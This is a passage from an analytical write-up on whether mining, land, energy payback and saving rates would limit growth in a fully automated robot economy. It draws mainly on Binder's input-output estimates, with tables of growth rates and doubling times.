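Rare earths occur together in ore, in proportions that miners cannot choose. Magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which makes up only a small part of the ore. To get enough dysprosium for five or ten times as many magnets, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, far more than anyone could use. Binder suggests stockpiling the surplus or throwing it away. He estimates that dysprosium would need 4 times as much mining capital per tonne if the economy were five times as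 large, and 7 times as much if it were ten times as large.

Even so, the effect on growth is small, because the economy needs so little of the metal. A robot maker could also switch to motors without rare earths, but ferrite magnets, the common alternative, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would be much bulkier.

Iridium is in shorter supply. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year, and one kind of equipment for making hydrogen from water uses about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. A year's production would therefore be enough for only about 19 gigawatts. But an older design uses no iridium or other platinum-group metals. Battery makers have likewise found ways to avoid cobalt, which is almost entirely a by-product of copper and nickel mining.

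Nickel is harder to rule out as a constraint because little of it is in rich deposits. Binder estimates that its capital cost per tonne would be 2.5 times today's in an economy five times as large, and 4 times today's in one ten times as large. The same area of the Pacific floor contains about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land. As of 2025, no company was mining there commercially because international regulators had not finished writing the rules.

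### How much costlier mining slows growth

To see how all this affects the growth rate, Binder multiplied the capital that each mining industry needs and solved the input-output model again. He started from 0.788 per year, the rate at emergency utilization with the cost of robots and computing included.

| Mining industry | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
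| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Stone, sand and other minerals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| All together | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

In the bottom row, all mining needs 20 times as much capital, and the economy doubles every four years instead of every ten and a half months. Most of that slowdown comes from oil and gas, which use far more capital than any other kind of mining. But an economy short of oil would not keep drilling with 20 times as much capital when it could get its energy elsewhere.

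For metals, Binder thinks the copper group would realistically need 2 to 3 times the capital over the first several doublings, and iron and other ores about 1.5 times. He puts the combined loss at about 0.02 per year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week. The losses in the two metal rows add up to only about 0.01, so his figure already includes a margin. He also leaves out substitution, which would reduce the loss further.

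One omission, however, makes the estimated loss too small. The calculation multiplies the capital that mines need but not the electricity, explosives and spare parts they use up, although poorer ore requires more of those too. Including them might double the loss, but hardly more, because mining accounts for only about 4 percent of what goes into new capital.

The copper row is also a way to test the mineralogical barrier. The simple formula

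g = 0.788 / (1 + 0.0026 × (m − 1))

matches every figure in that row, where m is the multiple of today's mining capital. If the barrier made these metals 100 times as costly to mine, growth would be 0.63 per year. If it made them 1,000 times as costly, growth would be 0.22, and the economy would double only every three years. This assumes that capital needs rise as steeply as energy use and that no one replaces copper with aluminium. A group of metals that now ties up about a quarter of 1 percent of capital would then tie up more than 70 percent. Complements behave this way in the growth model too, where a negligible share of spending becomes the largest one as the economy grows.

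A forecaster who needs one number can subtract 0.02 from growth for metals and treat oil and gas separately. Binder's summary instead doubles the capital for all mining, including oil and gas, which reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.70. He means this reduction to cover both poorer ore and the cost of replacing fossil fuels, so subtracting more for energy would count that cost twice.

### Land

Land has no grade that declines smoothly, and factories cannot produce it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for an increase of about two orders of magnitude. On the harshest assumption, that built-up land must grow in proportion to the economy, their figures allow the economy to grow 67-fold before it covers all habitable land, which would take about six years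 if it doubled every year.

A real economy would use land less wastefully. When land is expensive, builders add floors, and much of today's built-up land is used for houses and gardens, which robots don't need. But a taller building takes more steel per square metre of floor, so capital replaces land only at a rising cost. The elasticity of substitution is again unknown, and it starts to matter after roughly six doublings.

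Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits on land and energy still allow growth above 30 percent a year if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. A hundredfold increase at exactly 30 percent a year takes about 17 and a half years. Their conclusion is compatible with the six-year figure because they asked whether growth could become explosive, not how long it could last.

### How far the historical record applies

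The growth model is consistent with both Davidson and Hadshar's argument that shortages have never capped GDP and their critic's reply that, for most of the past, people lived at the limits of their land. In a farming society where landowners receive a third of income, gross growth halves after three doublings, so people soon fill the land they have. That takes 20 doublings in an economy where resource owners receive 5 percent of income.

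Technology is much of the reason the share became so small. Farmers learned to grow more on each hectare, and manufacturers moved into goods that need little land. An economy with fixed technology can only choose among methods engineers already know.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the historical record to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of the human population. A standard formula for the chance of rare events then gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold. The same formula gives 48 percent for a 23-fold speedup, which would make the economy double every year. They think the chance that such a bottleneck prevents explosive growth is substantially lower than 40 percent, for two reasons. First, if technology keeps improving,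 growth in their model can become explosive even when doubling every input that investment can increase raises output by only 60 percent, and existing studies find higher returns. Second, even if such a bottleneck exists, replacing human workers with AI could still produce explosive growth for some time. The formula is weak evidence in any case, because there is only one past bottleneck to count.

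The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, says more specifically that the world cannot produce 30 times its present GDP with resources "of the kind that we are currently using." He is right about copper, since an economy 30 times as large would need about four times as much as geologists think exists. But aluminium could replace copper in most wires. Morris's position is therefore closer than it sounds to that of Binder, who argued in the interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Morris expects a thirtyfold expansion to require profound changes over a century of growth at 3.5 percent, whereas an economy that doubled every year would have to make them in five years.

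That speed makes the objection about soaring prices a strong one. The world mines 23 million tonnes of copper a year, which adds about 3 percent to the 800 million already in use, roughly matching the growth of the economy. To expand that stock at a rate of 0.69 per year, companies would have to mine 24 times as much. The real requirement is smaller, because only the industries that make capital goods have to double. But no mining industry could meet even a fraction of it at once, so prices would very likely soar.

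However, a high price does not in itself slow the whole economy. When copper sells for five times what it costs to mine, buyers lose what mine owners gain, and the owners can invest the profit in more mines. Growth slows because mining uses capital and energy, and because new mines take time to open. If companies spend evenly over five years to build a mine while the economy grows at 0.59 per year, the wait multiplies the capital tied up in each mine by about six. According to the mining table, a sixfold increase for all metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.05 per year, so the price spike is mainly a reason to expect a slow start.

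For the first three or four doublings, then, the historical argument is roughly right for metals even with fixed technology, because substitutes already exist and the remaining ore is poorer but usable. After ten or more doublings the argument no longer helps, because no past economy has grown a thousandfold without improving its technology. If iron mining doubled every year from its present rate, it would exhaust every identified deposit in under eight years. Miners could then turn to ordinary rock, which is about 5 percent iron, roughly a tenth of the grade of good ore. If the inverse rule still held at that grade, each tonne of iron would need ten times as much mining capital, and growth would fall only to about 0.71. But each tonne of iron would also leave about 20 tonnes of crushed rock, which would take energy to move and land to store.

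## Adding energy

Most ways around a shortage of materials take more energy. Aluminium can replace copper if smelters get enough electricity, and ordinary rock can replace iron ore if miners have enough energy to crush it. Energy has no substitute, because every process uses it, and it cannot be recycled. A foundry can melt down an old robot for its steel, but it can't recover the heat used to make that steel. An economy that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as much energy a year, and it has to build the power stations, panels and lines to supply that energy.

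### The energy payback bound

Building an energy system takes energy, which limits how fast the system can grow. Its energy payback time, T, is the time it needs to deliver as much energy as people used to build it. To add one unit of energy a year to its supply, an economy has to spend T units. If it spends a share f of its energy in this way, the supply grows at

g = f/T

The share f cannot exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 1/T, even if robots and factories take no energy at all.

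The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts T at 1.57 years for an economy that gets its electricity from solar panels made with current methods. Such an economy can grow at a rate of at most 1/1.57, or 0.64 per year, so it takes at least 13 months to double. It grows more slowly than this because other industries need energy too. Binder's model gives 0.48 per year, so f is 0.48 × 1.57, or 0.75. Three quarters of the electricity therefore goes into expanding and maintaining the power supply, including what its suppliers use, leaving a quarter for expanding everything else.

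Energy analysts quote energy return on investment more often than payback time. It is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent on it. A panel with a payback time of 1.57 years and a life of 25 years returns about 16 times the energy spent on it. A plant with a payback time of five years and a life of 80 years also returns 16 times, but an economy that relied on it could grow at no more than 0.20 per year. A forecaster therefore needs the payback time, because a source with a high lifetime return can still limit an economy to slow growth.

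### Four kinds of energy source

The economist Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, extends the Solow model by adding energy, E, as a third input:

Y = A × K^α × E^ε × L^(1−α−ε)

Here ε is energy's share of income. Lemoine finds that how the economy obtains E determines whether output per person can grow in the long run. He distinguishes four kinds of source.

Harvested energy, such as firewood, comes from a fixed area of land. As the population grows, there is less of this land per person, so output per person falls unless technology improves fast enough. If 30 percent of income goes to energy, land accounts for half of what it takes to produce energy, and the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology has to improve by 0.15 percent a year to keep output per person constant.

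Mined energy means coal. People can open more mines, and more miners can get more coal out of each mine, so the energy supply can keep up with the population. Output per person then holds steady without technical progress, and even slow progress makes it rise.

Tapping oil or gas takes labour, capital and energy to drill a well, but underground pressure then pushes the fuel out, and extra workers do not increase the flow. If other inputs cannot easily replace energy in drilling, and each well yields too little energy, the economy cannot spare enough to drill the next wells and output per person declines. Energy analysts call this danger the "net energy cliff."

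Solar panels are manufactured. Like wells, they need nearly all their inputs at the start, but factories can keep making them without first finding a deposit. An economy that relies on poor panels can decline in the same way as one with poor wells. However, manufactured energy is the only kind that can drive growth by itself. In an ordinary panel factory, this requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between energy and the other inputs. Energy then takes over nearly all of the work of making panels. With a constant population, Lemoine's formula for the growth of the energy supply amounts to

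g = 1/T − λ − ρ

Here T is the payback time when energy is the only input that matters, λ is the share of panels that wear out each year, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The growth rate is the payback bound, 1/T, minus λ and ρ. If T is 1.57 years, λ is 4 percent and ρ is 2 percent, the energy supply grows at 0.58 per year.

An elasticity above 1 seems unlikely in a factory staffed by people, because more electricity can't replace the technician who repairs the furnace. Lemoine cites an imprecise estimate of 0.42 for mining. He considers robots the other way to reach the same result.

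### Robots and panels that build each other

Models of robots and growth generally ignore the energy that robots use, as Lemoine points out, and scarce energy would tend to stop the growth they predict. The simple models in the earlier sections ignore it too. Running the robots takes little power at first. Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt for a robot's body, and its share of a server adds roughly 0.4 kilowatts. But a million robots become a billion after only ten doublings, and a billion robots working around the clock would use about 12,000 terawatt-hours a year, two fifths of what the world's power stations generate now.

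In Lemoine's last model, robots and energy make solar panels, and robots and energy also make robots. If robots and energy have equal weight in both processes, his equations become

yearly change in panels = A_P × √(R_P × E_P) − λP

yearly change in robots = A_R × √(R_R × E_R) − ψR

P is the number of panels and R the number of robots. R_P and E_P are the robots and energy used to make panels, and R_R and E_R are those used to make robots. A_P and A_R measure how productive the two processes are, and ψ is the share of robots that wear out each year. Each panel supplies q units of energy a year. The rest of the economy gets the remaining robots and energy.

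Neither stock can grow for long without the other. If the number of panels stayed fixed, each new robot would have less energy to work with and would add less output, just as each extra machine adds less in Solow's economy when the number of workers is fixed. If both stocks double, the energy supply and the output of both processes also double, because the model has no fixed input.

Growth also requires the two processes to produce enough to outrun wear and impatience. With equal weights, Lemoine's condition is

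q × A_P × A_R > 4 × (ρ + λ) × (ρ + ψ)

The three productivities multiply, so very good panels can make up for robots that are hard to build. If 4 percent of panels and 15 percent of robots wear out each year and the discount rate is 2 percent, the right side is 0.041. If the three productivities multiply to more than that, growth is endless even without technical progress.

Writing the same expression as an equation, with g added inside both brackets, gives the growth rate g. If the product is 1, panels and robots grow at 0.39 per year. Doubling the energy from each panel raises the rate to 0.59. The rate less than doubles because the robots are no easier to make.

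People still produce the final goods in this model, so consumers gain much less than these rates suggest. Output per person grows at ε/(1−α) times the growth rate of the energy supply. If energy earns 5 percent of income and capital a third, an energy supply that grows at 0.39 per year raises output per person by only 3 percent a year. This restriction would disappear if robots could also do people's work in producing final goods.

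The model also assumes that sunny land and the minerals in panels are plentiful, which is reasonable for many doublings. But it does not predict a growth rate, because nobody has measured A_P or A_R. A forecaster needs engineering data to predict one.

### How far fossil fuels could carry growth

The first robot factories would run largely on fossil fuels and could use that energy to build solar panels. The solar payback bound would therefore not apply until fossil fuels ran short or people chose to stop burning them. Lemoine argues that earlier societies may also have needed coal and then oil to become rich enough to develop solar power.

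Oil would run short first, and an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates when. Mined copper stays in use, but most oil is burned, so Binder counts only the oil that went into making today's capital, for example in smelting steel and producing cement. He puts this at about a third of all the oil ever extracted, or 500 billion barrels. Doubling the world's capital would take another 500 billion, plus whatever the economy burned in the meantime, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain.

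| Fuel | Extracted so far | Recoverable amount left | Largest economy it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,570 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | 2 to 4 times today's |
| Natural gas | 150 trillion cubic metres | 790 trillion cubic metres | 8 to 10 times today's |
| Coal | 400 billion tonnes | More than 9,600 billion tonnes | Not limited by geology |

Binder says in his main text that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust oil, but in the appendix he gives a limit of about twofold. Dividing the remaining oil by the amount needed to double today's capital implies that the economy could grow to 2.5 to 3 times its present size. At one doubling a year, it would reach that size in about a year and a half.

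The rate of extraction would be a problem sooner. Producers pump about 100 million barrels a day, so the oil for the first doubling equals 19 to 27 years of present output. To double in one year by the same methods, the economy would need about 20 times today's daily output. As with copper, the real requirement is lower, and many engines and boilers could also run on gas or electricity.

Gas could support about three doublings, and coal many more, but Binder rules coal out because burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If people accepted that damage, the economy could grow faster for longer, so a forecast that leaves out fossil fuels after the first few doublings is partly a prediction about policy.

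### Growth on nuclear or solar power

To model an economy without fossil fuels, Binder replaces every industry's fuel purchases with electricity. An electric motor wastes less energy than an engine, so he assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. This raises total electricity demand by 42 percent. He then models new power industries using cost estimates from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which specify how much electronics, metal and construction each technology needs.

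The baseline growth rate is again 0.79 per year, at emergency utilization and before construction delays. If the economy keeps burning fossil fuels but extracting oil and gas takes five times as much capital, growth falls to 0.58. It falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and batteries. The doubling time rises from under 11 months to 14, 17 and 18 months.

The nuclear and solar figures use projected costs for 2030. The table shows how much the choice of year matters.

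| Source of all electricity | Growth rate with 2023 technology | 2030 technology | 2035 technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A forecast that holds technology fixed should use a column for existing technology. With 2023 technology, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries doubles every 22 months. Anyone who quotes 0.45 is assuming several years of progress in making panels and batteries.

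Storage matters more than the panels themselves. At 2023 costs, adding four hours of storage lengthens the whole economy's payback time, 1/g, from 1.6 years to 2.7. Four hours is not enough for a night, and if twelve hours cost three times as much, the payback time would be about 4.8 years and growth would fall to roughly 0.2 per year. A real grid could avoid much of this slowdown by combining solar with wind or nuclear power. Some factories could also run only in daylight, but the starting rate of 0.79 assumes they run day and night. The figures also leave out long-distance transmission and backup.

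Binder's headline growth rate of 0.59 accounts for construction delays but includes a reduction of only 0.09 for poorer ore and the loss of fossil fuels combined. His own figures for electrified economies suggest a much larger reduction. Subtracting 0.02 for metals and applying the same delays gives growth of about 0.42 with nuclear power and 0.38 with solar and batteries, both at 2030 costs, or 0.32 with solar and batteries at 2023 costs. The economy then doubles every 1.6 to 2.2 years instead of every 1.2.

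The nuclear figure is probably too high, because this calculation uses an average delay of only six months for structures. If companies spent evenly over five years to build a reactor while the economy grew at 0.42 per year, the wait would more than triple the capital tied up in it. Solar panels can be installed much faster, so solar power could be the better choice for a rapidly growing economy, even though nuclear power does better in the comparison without delays.

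### Which industries take longest to pay back

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at the same problem industry by industry. It computes how long each industry's capital takes to produce as much of the industry's own product as is needed to replace that capital, including what suppliers use. For power stations, this is the time they take to generate the electricity used in making and maintaining power stations.

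The calculation starts from a faster economy than before, which grows at 1.15 per year on fossil fuels without construction delays. Plants run at emergency utilization and firms pay for robots and computing, as in the 0.79 case, but the economy no longer builds offices, car parks and other things that only human workers need.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy | Growth bound | Payback time with solar power | Growth bound |
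|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 89 |
| Electricity | 30 days | 12 | 1.57 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 13 | 29 days | 13 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20 | 19 days | 19 |
| Computing | 10 days | 36 | 10 days | 36 |
| Actual growth of the whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

Binder correctly concludes that energy is the tightest bottleneck even with present technology, because oil and gas have the longest payback time. But the bound of 9 per year is so far above the economy's growth rate of 1.15 that it hardly restricts growth. The bounds are loose because each counts only one product. For example, machine-tool makers need few machine tools to expand, but they also need buildings, steel and power. Energy is a tight limit only in the solar economy, where the bound of 0.64 is close to the actual rate of 0.48.

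To find out how much the need for energy slows the fossil-fuelled economy, Binder also removed every energy input from the model. Growth rose from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. So even with free and unlimited energy, an economy with these production methods would take five and a half months to double, because it would still have to make steel, machine tools and other capital goods.

These figures cannot be combined with those for the slower starting point. The solar economy here no longer has to build offices, yet it grows at 0.48, less than the 0.61 for solar without storage at 2023 costs. The two calculations must therefore assign different costs to the solar industry. A forecaster should take both the starting rate and the loss from the same calculation.

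### A solar power system that lasts one year

The discussion so far assumes panels like those that factories make today. Binder then asks how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering, using known physics and no nanotechnology.

The energy needed to build something is its mass multiplied by the energy needed to make each kilogram. For the main metals, there is little room to reduce the energy per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed that. Mass is much easier to cut. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. As with other capital, such durability is mostly wasted in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designs every component to last one year.

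Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. At a sunny site, each square metre would deliver about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Building the panel and the equipment that collects its power would take about 150,000 joules for every watt they deliver. A watt is one joule per second, so they would generate that much energy in 150,000 seconds, or 1.7 days.

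If all the energy is reinvested, a payback time of 1.7 days gives a doubling time of 1.2 days. But this only works for a factory that is beside the panels and stops at night. The table adds the other requirements one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels beside the factory, no storage | 1.2 days |
| Batteries for the night | 3 days |
| A power line of 1,000 kilometres | 7 days |
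| Time to process materials and install equipment | 9 days |
| The factories that make all this, and the time to build them | 16 days |

Batteries take a lot of energy to make because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a material can store and sets a minimum on the energy needed to make it. Binder chooses batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, but the ore is almost free. Over long distances the batteries also save metal, because a power line without them has to be thick enough to carry the midday peak. At 1,000 kilometres, the system recovers the energy used to build it in 10.4 days with storage and 12.3 days without.

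Processing takes little time if the factories stand next to one another and robots do all the work. On average, the energy goes in about two and a half days before the system starts producing. Building the factories takes energy too. An aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy to build as passes through it in 16 days. That energy is negligible if the cell runs for decades. But in an economy that grows at a rate of g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old. If the economy doubles every 13 days, the average cell has run for 19 days, and building it has added 86 percent to the energy used to make its aluminium so far.

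Adding up all 36 processes gives a payback time, in days, of

T = 10.4 + 154g

The first term is the energy that goes directly into the grid, and the second is the factories' share. Faster growth lengthens the payback time because it leaves less time to use each factory. At the limit g = 1/T, so 154g² + 10.4g = 1. This gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Processing materials and building the factories also take time, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

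The result is fairly robust to changes in the assumptions. Across four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days. With up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each step in the supply chain, it is still about a month or less. Binder also repeated the calculation for the design with a long power line and storage, assuming that factories need as much capital as today's, and found a doubling time of 32 days, excluding these delays. Most of the improvement over present solar power therefore comes from the light, short-lived equipment rather than from optimistic assumptions about the factories.

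### Present technology and an untested design

Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers do not yet make double-layer perovskite panels on a commercial scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28 percent of sunlight, and Binder assumes 25 percent for a finished panel. The battery's catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used Claude to help design the system and to estimate the lightest plant that could perform each manufacturing step. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components.

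Some materials could run short early. A system that supplied 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings above the present world supply, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, both of which go into the perovskite. Plenty of iodine could be extracted from seawater at a higher price, and Binder thinks that designs without caesium should be possible. Copper would last much longer, because the system would need only 88 million tonnes, less than a tenth of reserves.

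The design therefore belongs in a forecast that assumes technology will improve. With fixed technology, solar power has a payback time of 1.57 years by Binder's estimate, and an electrified economy grows at a rate of 0.37 per year with solar panels and batteries or 0.48 with nuclear power. A forecast of "doubling in weeks" for an economy with today's panels and batteries is too fast by a factor of about 40.

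The design would not let the whole economy double every 16 days, either. It would make energy so cheap that other industries would limit growth, and with present methods they allow growth of about 1.5 per year. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much below the new limit for energy, but he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. His calculation is good evidence that energy need not prevent very fast growth, but it doesn't show whether other industries could grow as fast.

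### The objection that solar panels pay back too slowly

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that energy payback rules out the paper's doubling time of about a year for solar-powered factories. The reader cited a review of studies in which panels take one to four years to repay the energy used to make them. The system would also need energy storage, because smelters and chip factories cannot tolerate long shutdowns, and the factories themselves take energy to build. The reader therefore estimated that such a factory would need years to copy itself.

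The objection is largely right about present technology, though it wrongly treats payback time as doubling time. A payback time of one to four years allows doubling in eight months to 2.8 years. But studies often count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which makes the payback time look shorter than it is for an all-electric economy. Binder's figures lead to a similar conclusion, since an economy with 2023 panels and batteries takes almost two years to double even without construction delays.

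Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate the energy used to make it. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in about a day or two on sunlight alone. It shows that a solar collector can collect the energy needed to build it within days, but duckweed does not have to deliver electricity at night or to a factory 1,000 kilometres away. In Binder's design, those tasks take more energy than the panels do. The same reader expected nuclear fusion to outperform solar power if superhuman AI became abundant, but Binder suspects fusion plants would be so large that they would take even longer to build than today's reactors.

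The first reader accepted that payback times could fall a great deal, but predicted that fragility would limit how far, since a panel that cannot survive a windstorm is useless. This is a fair worry about a plastic film held down by staples, but replacing damaged panels would take little energy. In the version with batteries and a long power line, the panels account for only about a sixth of the energy that goes into the system, or 1.8 days of its output. Even if storms destroyed every panel once a month, making new ones would take about 6 percent of the system's output, not counting the factories. The interruptions would do more harm, because the batteries hold enough for a night and a wrecked solar field might take longer than that to replace.

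## Starting from today's economy and deciding how much to reinvest

An economy grows at its maximum rate only if it consumes nothing and already has every industry at the right size. People consume most of what they produce, and today's industries mostly serve that consumption. Consumption lowers the growth rate for as long as it continues, while the wrong mix of industries delays growth for several years but doesn't affect the growth rate after that.

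### How much people choose to save

Economists usually work out how much people save by using a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose people give up one unit of consumption today and invest it at a yearly return r. A year later they can consume roughly 1 + r units, but they value each of those units less. This is partly because they are impatient, or doubt that they will be around to enjoy them, and so discount the future at a rate ρ. They will also be richer, and an extra unit matters less to a rich person. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of θ × g, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

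People keep postponing consumption until the return just makes up for both effects, so r = ρ + θg, and therefore

g = (r − ρ)/θ

In an automated economy with nothing in fixed supply, capital grows at its rate of return, r, if its owners reinvest everything, so r is the maximum growth rate. The table applies the rule to a return of 0.59 per year, Binder's figure after accounting for resource costs and construction delays.

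| θ | Growth rate if ρ is 0.02 | Growth rate if ρ is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 (doubles in 1.2 years) | 0.49 (1.4 years) |
| 1.35 | 0.42 (1.6 years) | 0.36 (1.9 years) |
| 1.5 | 0.38 (1.8 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| 2 | 0.29 (2.4 years) | 0.25 (2.8 years) |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports estimates of θ from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. When θ is below 1, the rule can give impossible results. For example, with θ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.10, it gives a growth rate of 0.98, which would require people to reinvest more than they produce.

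The rule also needs care if growth keeps speeding up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data and capital increase each other until output becomes infinite within a finite time. The best amount of saving is then no longer obvious, a problem that doesn't arise when technology is fixed.

The choice of ρ is harder to defend than the choice of θ. Investors now earn about 5 percent a year, and income per person in rich countries grows at about 2 percent. With θ at 1.5, the rule reproduces these figures if ρ is 0.02. If ρ is 0.10, the rule implies that people today should be spending down their wealth. Binder considers a high ρ because a period of very fast growth might be dangerous, and people who fear war or catastrophe have less reason to save for later. That may be right, but it is a guess about how people in a future society will feel, and the higher ρ lengthens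 the doubling time by about four months.

### The adjustments added together

Binder stacks his adjustments in a single table. These are the results for plants running at emergency utilization.

| What the calculation includes | Assumption | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 2017 production methods, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | $30,000 per robot body, central estimate of the brain's computing power | 0.79 | 10½ months |
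| Poorer ore and loss of fossil fuels | Twice the capital for all mining | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | Six months on average for structures, one month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | θ of about 1.5, ρ of about 0.10 | 0.32 | 26 months |

The first three adjustments together add about four months to the doubling time, and consumption adds twelve. With all of them included, the economy doubles in 3 years if plants keep their present hours and in 1.2 years if they run continuously. The values of θ and ρ in the last row are the ones that fit Binder's results at all the operating hours he considers, apart from rounding.

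At a growth rate of 0.32, people reinvest about half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. This is very high by present standards, though Binder describes it as moderate. US private investment is about 18 percent of GDP, and part of that only replaces capital that wore out during the year. If people in the automated economy reinvested a fifth of net output instead of half, the economy would take five to six years to double.

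The third row also overstates growth for an economy that has given up fossil fuels, which would grow at only 0.32 to 0.42 per year before consumption. Applying the same saving rule lowers this to between 0.15 and 0.21, so the economy doubles every 3.2 to 4.7 years. The 4.7-year figure assumes solar panels and batteries at 2023 costs, so it is a better starting point than 26 months for a forecast that actually holds technology fixed.

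### A small automated sector inside a large economy

None of these rates applies at first, because an automated economy has to grow out of the existing one. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

Suppose investors divert a share f of the economy's present output, Y₀, into a new sector in which robots do all the work. The sector buys whatever it needs from outside and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K then grows for two reasons, its own reinvestment and the money from outside:

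yearly change in K = λK + fY₀

Here λ is the growth rate the sector could manage by itself. If it starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY₀/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes κ units of capital, that happens when K equals κY₀. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λκ/f)

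The table uses a κ of 2.7, the ratio of US capital to GDP.

| Share of output diverted (f) | λ = 0.32 | λ = 0.59 | λ = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 9.1 years | 5.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 1% | 14 years | 8.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.1% | 21 years | 12.5 years | 9.7 years |

At a λ of 0.59 per year, cutting the outside investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the time. Halving f halves the new sector at every date, and a sector half as large needs at most one more doubling to catch up, which takes 14 months at this λ. A forecast is therefore much more sensitive to an error in λ than to whether investors put 1 percent or 2 percent of output into robot factories.

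Thirteen percent is roughly what the US now spends on physical capital, including housing, and Binder treats it as an upper bound because the rest of the economy makes things an automated sector could not use. Even that is optimistic, because much of the 13 percent replaces old roofs and worn-out lorries, and the old economy would start to shrink if it all went to robot factories. However, κ is probably too high. A sector that grows at 0.59 per year by reinvesting its net output needs only about 1.7 units of capital per unit of that output. Using that ratio would shorten the times in the middle column by about nine months.

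The bigger weakness is the assumption that the new sector can buy anything it wants. Thirteen percent of US output is over $3 trillion a year, and the country's machine builders could not supply machine tools on that scale if all the orders came at once.

### Changing the mix of industries

In the second part of his study, Binder drops the separate sector and follows the whole US economy industry by industry. Solving the problem for 398 industries would take too long, so he uses 71. Using the coarser data lowers the maximum growth rate at emergency utilization from 0.79 to 0.71 per year.

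An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of every industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its plant allows. New investment can use only the output left after the economy has supplied its factories with inputs, replaced worn-out capital and kept consumption at today's level. Foreign trade also stays at today's level, so domestic factories must make every additional machine.

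The planner's final goal hardly affects which industries to expand for most of the period. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in thirty years should spend most of that time building steelworks and machine shops, and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even when it is off the direct route. Robert Solow and two co-authors set it out in 1958. Here the motorway is the mix of industries that grows fastest, which is weighted heavily towards construction, machinery and metals.

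Machinery reaches that point quickly because a large economy can at first concentrate on expanding a very small industry. Machinery and primary metals both double within months, while construction takes somewhat longer.

Electricity and the other utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. Power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce. Energy is also already a large part of the economy, with little spare output to redirect, whereas a country that wants ten times as many lathes can take the steel from other uses.

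Binder therefore uses utilities as his measure of the economy's size. With emergency utilization and no construction delays, their output first doubles in 2.4 years, then again in another 1.4 and a third time in another 1.1. By then the economy is close to its maximum growth rate, doubling in just under a year. If plants keep their present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, almost two years longer.

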